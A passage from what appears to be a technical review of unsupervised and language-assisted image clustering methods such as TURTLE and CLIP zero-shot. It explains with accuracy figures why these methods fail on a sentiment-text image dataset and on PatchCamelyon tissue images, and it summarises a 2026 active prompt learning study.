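| TURTLE | number of classes, one or more pretrained encoders |
| CLIP zero-shot | a name or description for every class, CLIP |
| GradNorm and DeepMORSE | number of classes, a dictionary of nouns, CLIP |
| Guided-clustering VAE | number of clusters, a guide for every training image |

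Pretrained features can fail in two ways, and the 26 datasets include examples of both. In one dataset, the images are printed sentences from film reviews, and the task is to separate positive from negative ones. A linear classifier trained with labels on DINOv2's features reached only 56.1%, where chance is about 50%, so these features contain little that such a classifier can use. Linear classifiers on CLIP's features reached 74% or more. But TURTLE requires a partition that is easy in both feature spaces, and its accuracy with DINOv2 and CLIP together was only 50% to 51%. CLIP's zero-shot classification, which is given a description of the two classes, mostly reached 59% to 71%.

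On PatchCamelyon, a set of tissue images with and without cancer, supervised linear classifiers reached 83% to 88% accuracy, so the features do contain the wanted distinction. TURTLE with two encoders reached only 50% to 53%. Another division of the images, perhaps by staining or tissue type, may have had a wider margin. Class names didn't solve this problem, since several versions of CLIP also had zero-shot accuracy close to chance.

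Language-assisted clustering has the same limits. A text counterpart computed from CLIP's image features can't distinguish two kinds of tissue if those features don't. If the features do distinguish them, the right words could in principle help separate them, but only if CLIP's text encoder associates those words with what is visible in the tissue. The guided-clustering VAE trains its own encoder on the original data, so it could learn a distinction that CLIP and DINOv2 don't capture. It would need a guide related to that distinction, such as a laboratory result for each tissue sample.

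A few labels may be easier to get than such a guide. Portella, Santos and Almeida (2026), in *Unsupervised Transfer Clustering for Mitigating Cold Start in Active Prompt Learning*, use HUME or TURTLE to form clusters and then ask a person to label one image from each, unless CLIP is already confident about it. They use the labels to adapt CLIP's text prompts to the dataset. On six of eight datasets, their approach did better than one that chose images with k-means, though its features already included the class names.
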